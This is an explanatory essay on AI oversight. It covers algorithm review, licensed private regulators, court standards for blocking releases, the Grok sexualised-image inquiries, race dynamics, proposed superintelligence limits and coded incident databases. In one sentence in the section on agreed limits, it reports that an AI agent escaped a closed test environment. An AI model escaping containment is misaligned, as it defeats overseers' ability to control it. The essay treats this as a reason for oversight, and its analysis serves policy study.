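Green also objects that human checks let vendors and agencies escape accountability. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after face recognition software produced a false match. Officers are supposed to treat a match only as a lead to investigate, so the department can blame careless officers and keep the software, while the vendor can say it never told anyone to make an arrest.

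A right to contest a decision brings in a human after the decision is made, usually at the request of the person affected. Under the European Union's data protection law, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for a human to intervene and challenge the result. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Hadfield says is often called, not quite accurately, a right to explanation. But the reviewer may work for the organisation that made the decision, and can correct one case without anyone changing the tool. People also can't contest decisions they don't know about, so the right wouldn't help patients like those whom the health-risk algorithm scored too low.

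Green instead proposes *institutional oversight*, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human check it plans will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval.

For the Kenwood gun detector, a trial with principals before the purchase would probably have exposed the problem with cancelled alerts. The agency bears the burden of proof, and a refusal is a real consequence. A check before purchase also comes earlier than accountability normally does. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes accountability as basically taking place afterwards, although officials may behave better because they expect it.

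Green's scheme has two gaps. Approval beforehand won't reveal a fault that appears in the third year of use, so the agency would have to return with results. Voters can also approve a bad tool: after a school shooting, parents may support a gun detector whatever its error rate. Public review makes it harder for officials to hide weak evidence, but this helps only if people care about the evidence.

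### Private regulators with a government licence

Green's scheme covers tools that governments use. Overseeing frontier developers raises two further worries, that the companies will come to dominate their regulator and that the regulator won't understand their technology. Economists call the first problem *capture*. Ball explains that capture needn't involve corruption, because a regulator that knows less than the companies finds it hard not to defer to them. Other groups can capture a regulator too. Lawyers or doctors, for example, might lobby a central AI regulator to require that a licensed professional review AI work that competes with theirs.

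Ball doubts that Congress would pay for enough expertise. The agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips lacks money and uses outdated computer systems, even though both parties support it. Ball acknowledges that the British and American testing institutes have hired capable experts. Hadfield thinks hiring is only part of the problem, because most knowledge of frontier models is secret and the largest models are too expensive for university researchers to reproduce.

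Both would therefore have government license private bodies to do most of the regulating. In the *regulatory markets* that Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the government sets an outcome. It might require that a model make it no easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Competing private regulators work out the tests and rules to achieve this. Every developer covered by the law has to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules, and a regulator that fails to deliver the outcome can lose its licence.

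Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that meets a private body's standards and is audited every year would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users do with its models. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This gives companies a reason to join, but someone injured because a certified developer was merely careless about misuse could no longer recover damages from it.

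The obvious objection to both plans is a *race to the bottom*, in which developers choose the most lenient regulator and the others relax their standards to win them back. As a safeguard, Ball proposes letting the government revoke a lax regulator's licence if the regulator overlooks one company's failings and a disaster follows. Every company that regulator certified would then lose protection, so careful companies should avoid lax regulators.

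Whether developers choose a stricter regulator depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $500 million. On financial grounds, the developer should choose a stricter regulator only if the yearly chance of revocation is above 4 percent. The government might hesitate to punish several large companies for one company's failure, and the threat is weaker still if those companies can get certified elsewhere within weeks.

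Hadfield similarly argues that a private regulator has a limited incentive to please its customers, because it would lose all of them if it lost its licence. She thinks capture is probably no more likely than with a public regulator, and may be less likely. FINRA, the private body that regulates American securities brokers, is a partial precedent. It can fine or expel brokers, and a government agency has to approve its rules. But FINRA has no competitors, so it provides no evidence about whether competition would weaken standards.

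Private regulation would be awkward to try in frontier AI because each regulator would have few customers. If ten developers divided their business equally among four regulators, each regulator would have an average of 2.5 customers, and losing one would cost it 40 percent of its income. Ball suggests making private regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many can come from the industry. Those rules would reduce individual conflicts of interest, but the regulator would still depend on its customers for income.

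Hadfield's answer to scarce expertise also works better for some harms than others. A government can judge a private regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but catastrophes are too rare for this method. A regulator that tolerated a 1 percent chance of disaster each year would still have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. To detect the problem, officials would have to judge the quality of the regulator's tests, which takes much of the expertise they were trying to do without.

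### Who can block a release

Blocking a model's release is about the strongest consequence an oversight body can impose. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the part on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

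The standard for blocking a model is hard to meet because the developer holds most of the evidence, and the word "imminent" makes it harder. If tests suggested a 5 percent chance that a model would help someone kill 100,000 people within two years, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths, but the government might struggle to prove that any harm was imminent. NASA put a similar burden of proof on the engineers who wanted to postpone *Challenger*'s last launch. Hadfield and Ball also both rely on the threat that the government will revoke a careless evaluator's licence, which it can't do if evaluators aren't licensed.

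There is a good argument for involving a court, though, because officials could use a power to block models to punish a company they dislike or to help its rival. According to ARI, the Trump administration already applies unspecified criteria, which a company can hardly defend itself against. Here the government is the actor that needs to answer to a forum, such as a court. Hadfield's registry raises the same concern, because an official who can stop most commercial use of a model overnight could do so for bad reasons.

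Requiring the government to explain itself to a judge still leaves open what it should have to prove. A legislature could keep court review but require less proof, such as evidence of a substantial risk that the developer has not adequately addressed. It could also publish the criteria in advance and let an agency delay a release for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while the judge considers the case.

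Developers would object to the delay. Ball writes that every month matters in AI development because of competition with China, and a series of 30-day holds could make a company lose its lead. A hold's value depends partly on how the model is released. If a developer runs the model on its own computers, a judge can still order it to withdraw the model a month later, though some harm may already have happened. Once the developer has published the weights, it is too late for an order to withdraw the model.

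## How fixing models can leave gaps in governance

A judge can order a company to withdraw a model only if some public body has both the duty and the legal power to seek the order. A *governance gap* is a source of harm that no actor has both the duty and the power to address. For example, a company may be able to remove a danger but have no duty to, while the regulator responsible for protecting the public has no authority over the product.

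Critics often blame such gaps on *technical fixes*, meaning changes to a model or to the software around it. They may be making any of three claims:

- A fix stops the harm but leaves in place the decision that led to it.
- Fixes draw attention and political support away from changes to institutions.
- Some harms involve no faulty model and no careless company, so there is nothing for a fix to repair.

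One well-documented case can show that a fix left a decision unexamined, but it takes experiments or comparisons to show that fixes reduce support for regulation. The claim about harms that occur without a fault in the model is mostly an argument about incentives.

### Grok and the images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, and built into his social network X. All users got tools to generate and edit images in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). People began to post photographs of real people, mostly women but also children, and ask Grok to undress them. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate in putting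 the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Between those dates, xAI limited the image tools to paying users, which, according to Virginia's complaint, "simply made that generation profitable". Late on 14 January, xAI introduced restrictions for all users. It said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it now blocked users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, but it did not name the places. The next day Ofcom welcomed the change but said its investigation would continue, to get answers about "what went wrong and what's being done to fix it", according to Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk's climbdown*.

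xAI's announcement did not mention retraining. Blocking a feature by location or subscription is an organisation-level change, like an output filter, and the company can reverse it in minutes. The block also covers only the routes the company chooses. Virginia alleges that users could still make the images in Grok's separate app and on its website.

Ofcom had a reason to continue investigating, because the restrictions did not explain why the tool had been released in that form. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". According to internal documents, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot was growing towards an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

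Virginia and Oregon, which sued on 23 November 2026, go further, alleging that executives allowed sexual deepfakes in order to win market share, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Virginia's complaint cites Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage. The company replies that such images are abhorrent, that "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it promptly tightened its protections.

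These accounts call for different remedies. If outsiders found holes that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, better filters may be most of what xAI needs. If executives treated weak safeguards as a selling point, better filters would remove only one result of a strategy that could produce others, and the next risky feature will pass through the same tiny safety team. Testing today's Grok can't show which account is right, so an investigator would need the emails, risk assessments and launch approvals from 2025.

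### Where the inquiries stand

| Body | Started | What it is examining | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Whether X met its duties to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it | Open, with no findings; update due by the end of the year |
| European Commission | 26 January | Whether X handled the risks of its service as the Digital Services Act requires | Undecided |
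| California's attorney general | 14 January | Whether xAI and X broke state law by enabling the spread of the images | No known outcome |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Whether the companies broke consumer protection law | Before the courts |

xAI changed its product nine days after Ofcom first contacted X. Almost eleven months later, none of the three inquiries that began in January is known to have established how the tool came to be released.

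California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. CalMatters (2026) reports that Bonta appreciated the company's new restrictions but said their effect was unclear. In a later interview, he said that stopping "doesn't mean you get a pass on what you did", and that xAI still allowed paying subscribers to generate some sexualised content (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom planned its own tests of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts it controlled, which gave someone outside the company a way to check whether the fix worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented,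 though it does not say when this was tested.

The inquiries also kept up some pressure after the fix. In April, xAI's parent company SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to certain markets because of the inquiries, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

### How a fix can weaken an inquiry

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw from a site or make internet providers block it. But according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom can start the court process only while a site is still in breach. The letter doesn't discuss Grok, but it follows that a company facing this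 sanction can escape it with a quick fix, even one that would be easy to undo.

Part of the X investigation has already ended in a similar way. Ofcom discovered that some pornography on X remained open to accounts whose users had not proved their age, and X changed its system at once. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator then stopped pursuing X's duties to children and made no findings about them. The fault had little to do with Grok, and Ofcom can return to it if new evidence appears. Concentrating on illegal content is a defensible choice for a regulator with limited staff. But X never had to explain why its age checks had failed, or who should have noticed. This gap is in practice rather than in law. X still has the duty and Ofcom still has the power, but the fix removed the regulator's most urgent reason to ask.

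Britain's Online Safety Act left a gap around the separate Grok app. The Act mainly covers services where users share material with each other, search services and pornography. An image that a chatbot makes in a private conversation usually falls outside it, unless the image is pornographic, in which case the provider has to check users' ages. Ofcom (2026) therefore announced in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. Its authority over a picture made by the same chatbot depended on whether other users could see it.

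Other laws cover part of this gap. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own inquiry into X and xAI on 3 February, covering Grok's development and use. Three days later it became unlawful in the UK to create or request such images of a person without consent. This law puts a duty on users, who are numerous and hard to trace, rather than on the one company that could switch the feature off. A stricter filter on X would not have helped and might have sent determined users to the app.

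### Do technical fixes reduce support for regulation?

The Grok case shows that a fix can make an inquiry less urgent. More broadly, some scholars fear that researchers and governments will come to see social problems as technical ones and stop looking for other answers.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), sets out an early and much-cited version of this worry. It criticises research on fair machine learning, which at the time often took a dataset as given and looked for a formula that would make predictions fairer. Computer scientists routinely ignore everything outside the component they are working on, a habit called abstraction. Selbst and colleagues described five traps that this habit leads to when the goal is fairness. The table applies them to the gun detector at Kenwood High School.

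| Trap | The mistake | How it could arise at Kenwood |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that determines the outcome | Measuring the classifier's errors but not how principals respond to alerts |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it was not designed for | Using thresholds from one district's cameras in another district without new tests |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the full meaning of an idea such as fairness | Concluding from equal error rates that the police treated the boys fairly |
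| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people around it | Staff trust their own eyes less once the detector is running |
| Solutionism | Overlooking answers that involve no technology | Never asking whether counsellors would prevent more violence for the same money |

The list is still a useful set of questions, but technical work doesn't always fall into these traps. Obermeyer and colleagues made a technical repair by changing a training label, and they also studied how doctors responded to the scores. The traps also concern how researchers frame problems, so they don't show that lawmakers who hear about a fix lose interest in regulation.

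Balayn and Gürses addressed that question more directly in *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. They examined how European Union policy documents dealt with discrimination by AI and objected to the emphasis on *debiasing*, the technical removal of bias from datasets and models. They argued that this approach leaves technology companies to decide what counts as bias and how to measure it, and that it diverts policymakers from harms that don't appear in a model's outputs, including the loss of power when public bodies come to depend on a supplier.

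The EU's 2024 AI Act only partly confirms this fear. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it also bans some uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Debiasing evidently didn't displace every other measure. Balayn and Gürses could reply that the law might have been stronger without it, but there is no way to test this.

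Behavioural scientists have debated the same issue for longer. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguish policies that try to change individuals from policies that change the system in which individuals act. A campaign that urges people to calculate their carbon footprint belongs to the individual frame, and a carbon tax to the system frame. Chater and Loewenstein had both worked on individual-level policies, but came to think that these had mostly produced small effects and distracted from larger reforms. They also point out that companies that stand to lose from reform have promoted the individual frame. The oil company BP, for example, helped popularise the personal carbon footprint.

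The comparison with AI works only in part. Individual-level policies tend to be weak because they depend on millions of people changing their habits, whereas retraining a chatbot changes it for everyone at once. Retraining is more like a food company cutting salt from its recipes than a leaflet advising people to eat less of it. The point about motives applies better to AI, because a company that wants to avoid an audit has a reason to advertise how much its latest model has improved.

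Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested the distraction effect in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. Their *nudge*, a small change in how a choice is presented, was to enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. In six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy, introducing the nudge lowered support for the tax. The researchers think the nudge offered false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax, the effect disappeared and people still supported the nudge.

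However, an easy fix doesn't always have this effect. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) told some participants in a German experiment about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants then spent more on offsetting carbon emissions than participants who weren't told, apparently because the proposal alarmed them. Whether a fix reassures people seems to depend on the kind of fix.

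No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about a technical fix for an AI harm lowers support for regulating AI. The nearest evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), who showed headlines to 10,800 people in three survey experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. That counts against the idea that people have a limited amount of concern to divide among AI harms, but news that engineers have solved a problem may affect people differently from a headline that raises alarm.

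The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could describe the Grok images to three groups, tell the second and third about the restrictions of 14 January, and tell only the third that users still had ways round them. They could then ask everyone whether the investigation should continue. If people respond as they did in the carbon experiments, learning about the workarounds would restore much of the support lost by mentioning the restrictions.

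Events since January don't suggest a strong effect in this case. Three inquiries continued after the fix, two more states sued in November, and an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect at the start of December. (Vergnolle doubts the value of the ban and would rather see regulators enforce the rules they already have.) But images of abused children provoke unusual anger. Fixing a fault that nobody can see, such as a biased score, might end scrutiny more easily.

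### Harms without a faulty model or company

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and interactions of many actors, none of whom need be at fault. They argue that the usual way of investigating an accident or attack, looking for whoever acted last, misses this risk. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. Two nuclear powers are less likely to attack each other if each can retaliate with weapons that the other can't find. If AI made it easy to locate hidden launchers and submarines, each side would have more reason to strike first in a crisis, even though the AI was working as its makers intended.

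Competition between AI developers has a similar structure. Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model. A company that skips its last round of tests takes $1 billion in sales from a rival that doesn't. Each company that skips also adds $300 million to the expected accident losses of both, since a disaster would damage the whole industry. With these invented figures, company A's results are:

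| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | $0 | −$1.3 billion |
| A skips | +$0.7 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Whatever B does, A is $700 million better off if it skips the tests, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip them, and each ends up $600 million worse off than if both had tested. Replacing A's managers with more cautious people would not change these payoffs. Neither would fixing a fault in A's current model, because A would face the same choice with the next one.

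Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both must pay some attention to what people want. As AI takes over this work, companies and governments have a reason to rely on it more, because those that hold back fall behind. People then lose bargaining power, including the power to reverse the process. The changes reinforce each other, for instance when companies that no longer depend on workers lobby governments that no longer depend on income tax. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose influence without any AI system seizing power.

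Governments that rely on oil revenue are a partial parallel. They need less from taxpayers and are often less democratic, though political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to this.

Well-aligned AI systems might warn people that governments are becoming less responsive as AI replaces labour, and help them organise against it. Whether these systems would protect ordinary people depends on whom they serve and who can afford the best ones. A model that faithfully serves a company will help it cut its wage bill, and one that faithfully serves a government may help it manage without public support. The argument that governments will become less responsive is also a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but nobody has measured how quickly it operates, and voters can still change tax and ownership rules before they lose their leverage.

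### Agreed limits and the problem of measurement

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way out of the AI race in an essay on *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. They accept that good models are not enough, writing that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

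OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which may loosen as safety methods improve. The second is that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The argument for agreeing on this jointly, given in the table above, is that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI reported that in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

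The proposal is aimed at an institution, since it would create lasting rules that no one company owns. But the rules can't work without a way to tell how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

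A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calculates it after pretraining, on internal code excluded from the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This small change in perplexity corresponds to a large gain in ability, so a limit based on it would have to be very precise.

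Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable. A company with repetitive code would get a lower loss from an equally able model. Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If an agreement limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Thresholds for training compute have a similar weakness, as o1 also showed.

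An agreement holds only if breaking it is unprofitable. In the example of companies A and B, cheating is worth $700 million, so a $2 billion penalty would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 35 percent. If a developer can make its model much more capable without changing the agreed score, the chance of detecting this is zero and no penalty will deter it. The rules would need additional tests of finished models, and probably a single secret set of test material held by an outside body, so that all models faced the same test and nobody could train on it.

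Somebody also has to run the tests. Kaplan raised the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies, whereas OpenAI's essay named no one to check compliance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay also didn't set the first limit or a penalty. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a document meant to open a negotiation, but without a limit, a checker and a penalty, A and B have the same incentives as before.

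### How technical fixes can help regulators

An agreement on limits would be impossible without better measurement of models, which is technical work. OpenAI's essay ties the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Progress in monitoring would therefore determine how strict the limit had to be, and without reliable monitoring nobody could show that a developer had met the condition.

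Technical fixes can also give states and regulators a standard to hold companies to. Virginia's case against the makers of Grok relies on the claim that most major developers had already designed their products to prevent sexual images of real people. If no company knew how to do that, xAI could argue that it had taken all the care anyone could. Because others had done it, the state can argue that xAI chose to leave the safeguards out. In September, Ofcom (2026) gave technology companies weeks to introduce measures that stop illegal intimate images from spreading, a deadline that is reasonable only if such measures already exist.

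Fixes can also limit harm while regulators investigate. The restrictions of 14 January were incomplete, but they came within days, and without them the tool would have stayed open to paying users on X while Ofcom gathered evidence. They also came after regulators had started asking questions and Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans. This sequence suggests that institutional pressure produced the technical fix, although xAI's reasons are hard to prove. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, claimed the fix as a success for the Online Safety Act.

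Griffiths's letter to the House of Lords committee suggests several changes to Ofcom's powers. Ofcom could ask a court to act against a service that had stopped breaking the law but could easily start again. It could get a temporary order by showing urgency and a suspected breach, whereas it now needs nearly as much evidence as for a full order. Parliament could also let Ofcom itself require a company to act in an urgent case, before the investigation ends. A company could then no longer escape a court order merely by switching off a feature that it could switch back on the following month.

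## What incident records show about causes and responses

The Grok inquiries concern one product, so they can't show whether most AI harms come from models, organisations or weak rules. To look for patterns, researchers sort hundreds of incidents by cause. Two such studies found that technical faults in models account for a minority of reported harms, and both recommend putting more effort into other measures. Their counts help show where harms arise but, as at Kenwood, the best place to prevent them may be elsewhere.

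### How researchers compile and code incidents

Most of the data comes from three public databases. Volunteers and other contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Volunteers maintain the AIAAIC repository, which covers controversies about algorithms and automation as well as AI. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects news stories automatically.

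The databases define an incident differently. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harms and near misses. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) left out the OECD monitor because it collects incidents automatically and uses a broader definition.

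Researchers code incidents by writing a codebook of categories, reading the reports and assigning each incident to the categories that fit. Usually two people do this separately and then settle their disagreements. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) contrasts this kind of aggregate analysis with causal analysis of a single incident, which reconstructs what happened and why. Leveson's STAMP is a method of causal analysis. Aggregate analysis can reveal patterns that no single case would, but it has to reduce each incident to a few codes.

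One of those codes is often the *failure mode*, the specific way a system departed from what it should do. An incident's *primary* failure mode is the one the coders consider most directly involved in the harm.

### Causes of 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. They assigned each incident one primary failure mode and grouped the failure modes into four families.

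| Family | Incidents | Share | Most common failure mode in the family | Who can intervene, according to Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational or deployment failure | 779 | 58.5% | Violating the norms of the setting (398) | Those responsible for the product, its deployment and the rules |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% | Malicious use (228) | Platforms, through controls on users |
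| Model or technical failure | 196 | 14.7% | Unreliable performance (128) | Developers |
| Privacy failure | 59 | 4.4% | Leaks of private information | Developers and deployers |

Only 47 incidents were mainly about a model making things up. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but can't predict the harms most often reported.

The largest family does not correspond to the organisation level. It includes 227 cases of breaking rules or regulations, some of which better enforcement might have prevented. It also includes 146 cases in which people relied too heavily on an AI system or its design made it seem misleadingly human, and developers can train models to behave differently in such cases. Even a "violation of norms" can have a partly technical remedy. In 2023, Snapchat's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and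 colleagues treat this mainly as a failure of deployment, but the company had the registered ages and could have given them to a model trained to use them.

### The Almendralejo images and the Character.AI death

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which spread through messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues coded malicious use as the primary failure and noted the tool's lack of restrictions on depicting identifiable minors as a contributing failure.

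The girls had never used the app, so safety settings on their own accounts would not have helped. Jiao and colleagues see limits on what the image generator will produce as the decisive control, and recommend that such systems verify the consent of the people shown. The remedy is a change to the AI system, even though the cause is coded as the students' behaviour.

The company behind a nudification app has little reason to make that change. Li and colleagues found that in every such case where reports identified the tool, its makers had built it on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. Filtering the model's training data before release might delay app makers, but it can't affect copies already in circulation. Once copies are circulating, legislators would have to ban the apps or make app stores and payment firms stop dealing with them. This suggests intervening at the model level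 before release and at the institution level afterwards.

The second case is the teenager's suicide in 2024 that led to the *Garcia* lawsuit. Over several months, the boy formed a close relationship with a chatbot character on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues coded the primary failure as overreliance or misleadingly human design. They add that the app had no procedure for directing users who showed signs of self-harm to crisis help, and that it offered emotionally intimate conversation to a minor.

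Months of conversation can do harm even if no single message breaks a rule, so testing one answer at a time can miss the danger. Jiao and colleagues recommend evaluating whole sessions, letting guardians see how a child uses the app, and requiring escalation when a child seems to be at risk. These are mostly organisation-level changes, though training a model to detect danger that builds up slowly, as OpenAI has done, could support them.

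Character.AI eventually went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop offering open-ended chats to users under 18. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), the company acted under pressure from the press and regulators, before any of the families' lawsuits had ended. The coding depends on press accounts of a disputed case.

### From the coded cause to the remedy

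Two coders compared their work on 150 of the 1,331 incidents before discussing their differences. Their agreement on failure modes was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure defined as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Given how the codes are distributed, the coders must have chosen different failure modes for roughly a quarter of the incidents. By convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional.

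The totals for the four families may be more reliable than that. Coders disagreed most about whether an incident violated the norms of its setting or a formal rule, and about whether a use was improper or malicious. Both disagreements are between categories in the same family, so settling them differently would not change the family totals.

A more serious problem is that each incident has only one code, for the failure closest to the harm. A student who shares a fake nude is always closer to the harm than the engineers who trained the image generator. The method therefore favours deployment and misuse as causes, a weakness it shares with the event-chain investigations that Leveson criticises. The same kind of harm can also receive different codes. Of the 447 incidents involving the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, Jiao and colleagues coded 138 as violations of norms, 100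 as malicious use and 78 as breaches of rules.

News coverage skews the results in the same direction. About 86 percent of the incidents came from the automated OECD monitor, so news coverage largely determined which incidents the coders saw. Reporters can see armed police at a school but rarely see a training dataset or a skipped evaluation. Li and colleagues suspect that problems in design and development are under-reported, partly because companies have no incentive to publish what they find in testing. Harms that build up in private, such as dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a single event for a reporter to cover.

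A rough calculation shows how much the counts depend on the definition of a cause. Suppose that changing the model were the cheapest way to prevent every incident involving malicious use, overreliance or misleadingly human design. The model family would grow from 196 to 570 incidents, and the deployment family would shrink from 779 to 633. This assumption is deliberately generous, because many malicious users could switch to another model, but it nearly closes the gap without changing any facts about the incidents. The study is good evidence that a model can pass its tests and still be involved in harm to children, but it is much weaker evidence about the level at which additional money should be spent.

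### A broader set of incidents

Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents involving generative AI, affecting people of all ages. Their coders could assign as many failure modes as applied.

| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
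| Release | 9 | Uses the developer had not anticipated (6) |

This is consistent with Jiao and colleagues' finding that technical faults in the model are a minority. It doesn't confirm that organisations are the main source of harm. The largest group here is deliberate abuse by users, and the scheme has no separate family for failures by deployers. The design stage also includes developers' own decisions, such as collecting personal data without consent.

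Coders could assign several failure modes to each incident, but they assigned only 557 across 499 incidents, or about 1.1 each. Press reports probably seldom contain enough information to identify a second cause, since it is hard to believe that most incidents had only one. Court filings that cited invented cases were an exception. For these, the coders recorded both the chatbot's false output and the lawyer's failure to check it, and judged that the harm required both, so removing either would have prevented it.

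The findings also depend on which incidents are studied. An earlier analysis by De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues covered 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, and found that most harms were not malicious and mostly affected the person using the system. In the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied, most of the people harmed had not used the system. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to impersonate or sexualise someone else. But the earlier study used language models to classify the reports, so some of the difference may come from the method.

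### What happened after the incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined responses to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository. They developed their categories by hand, then used GPT-4 Turbo to apply them to all the incidents. An incident could have several responses.

| Response | Incidents | Share | Who most often acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% | AI companies (489) |
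| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | Regulators and government (220) |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 16.6% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | AI companies (97) |
| Fine, prosecution or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% | Regulators and government (101) |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 10.6% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% | General public (70) |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7.5% | Regulators and government (54) |
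| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | AI companies (53) |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4.4% | AI companies (39) |

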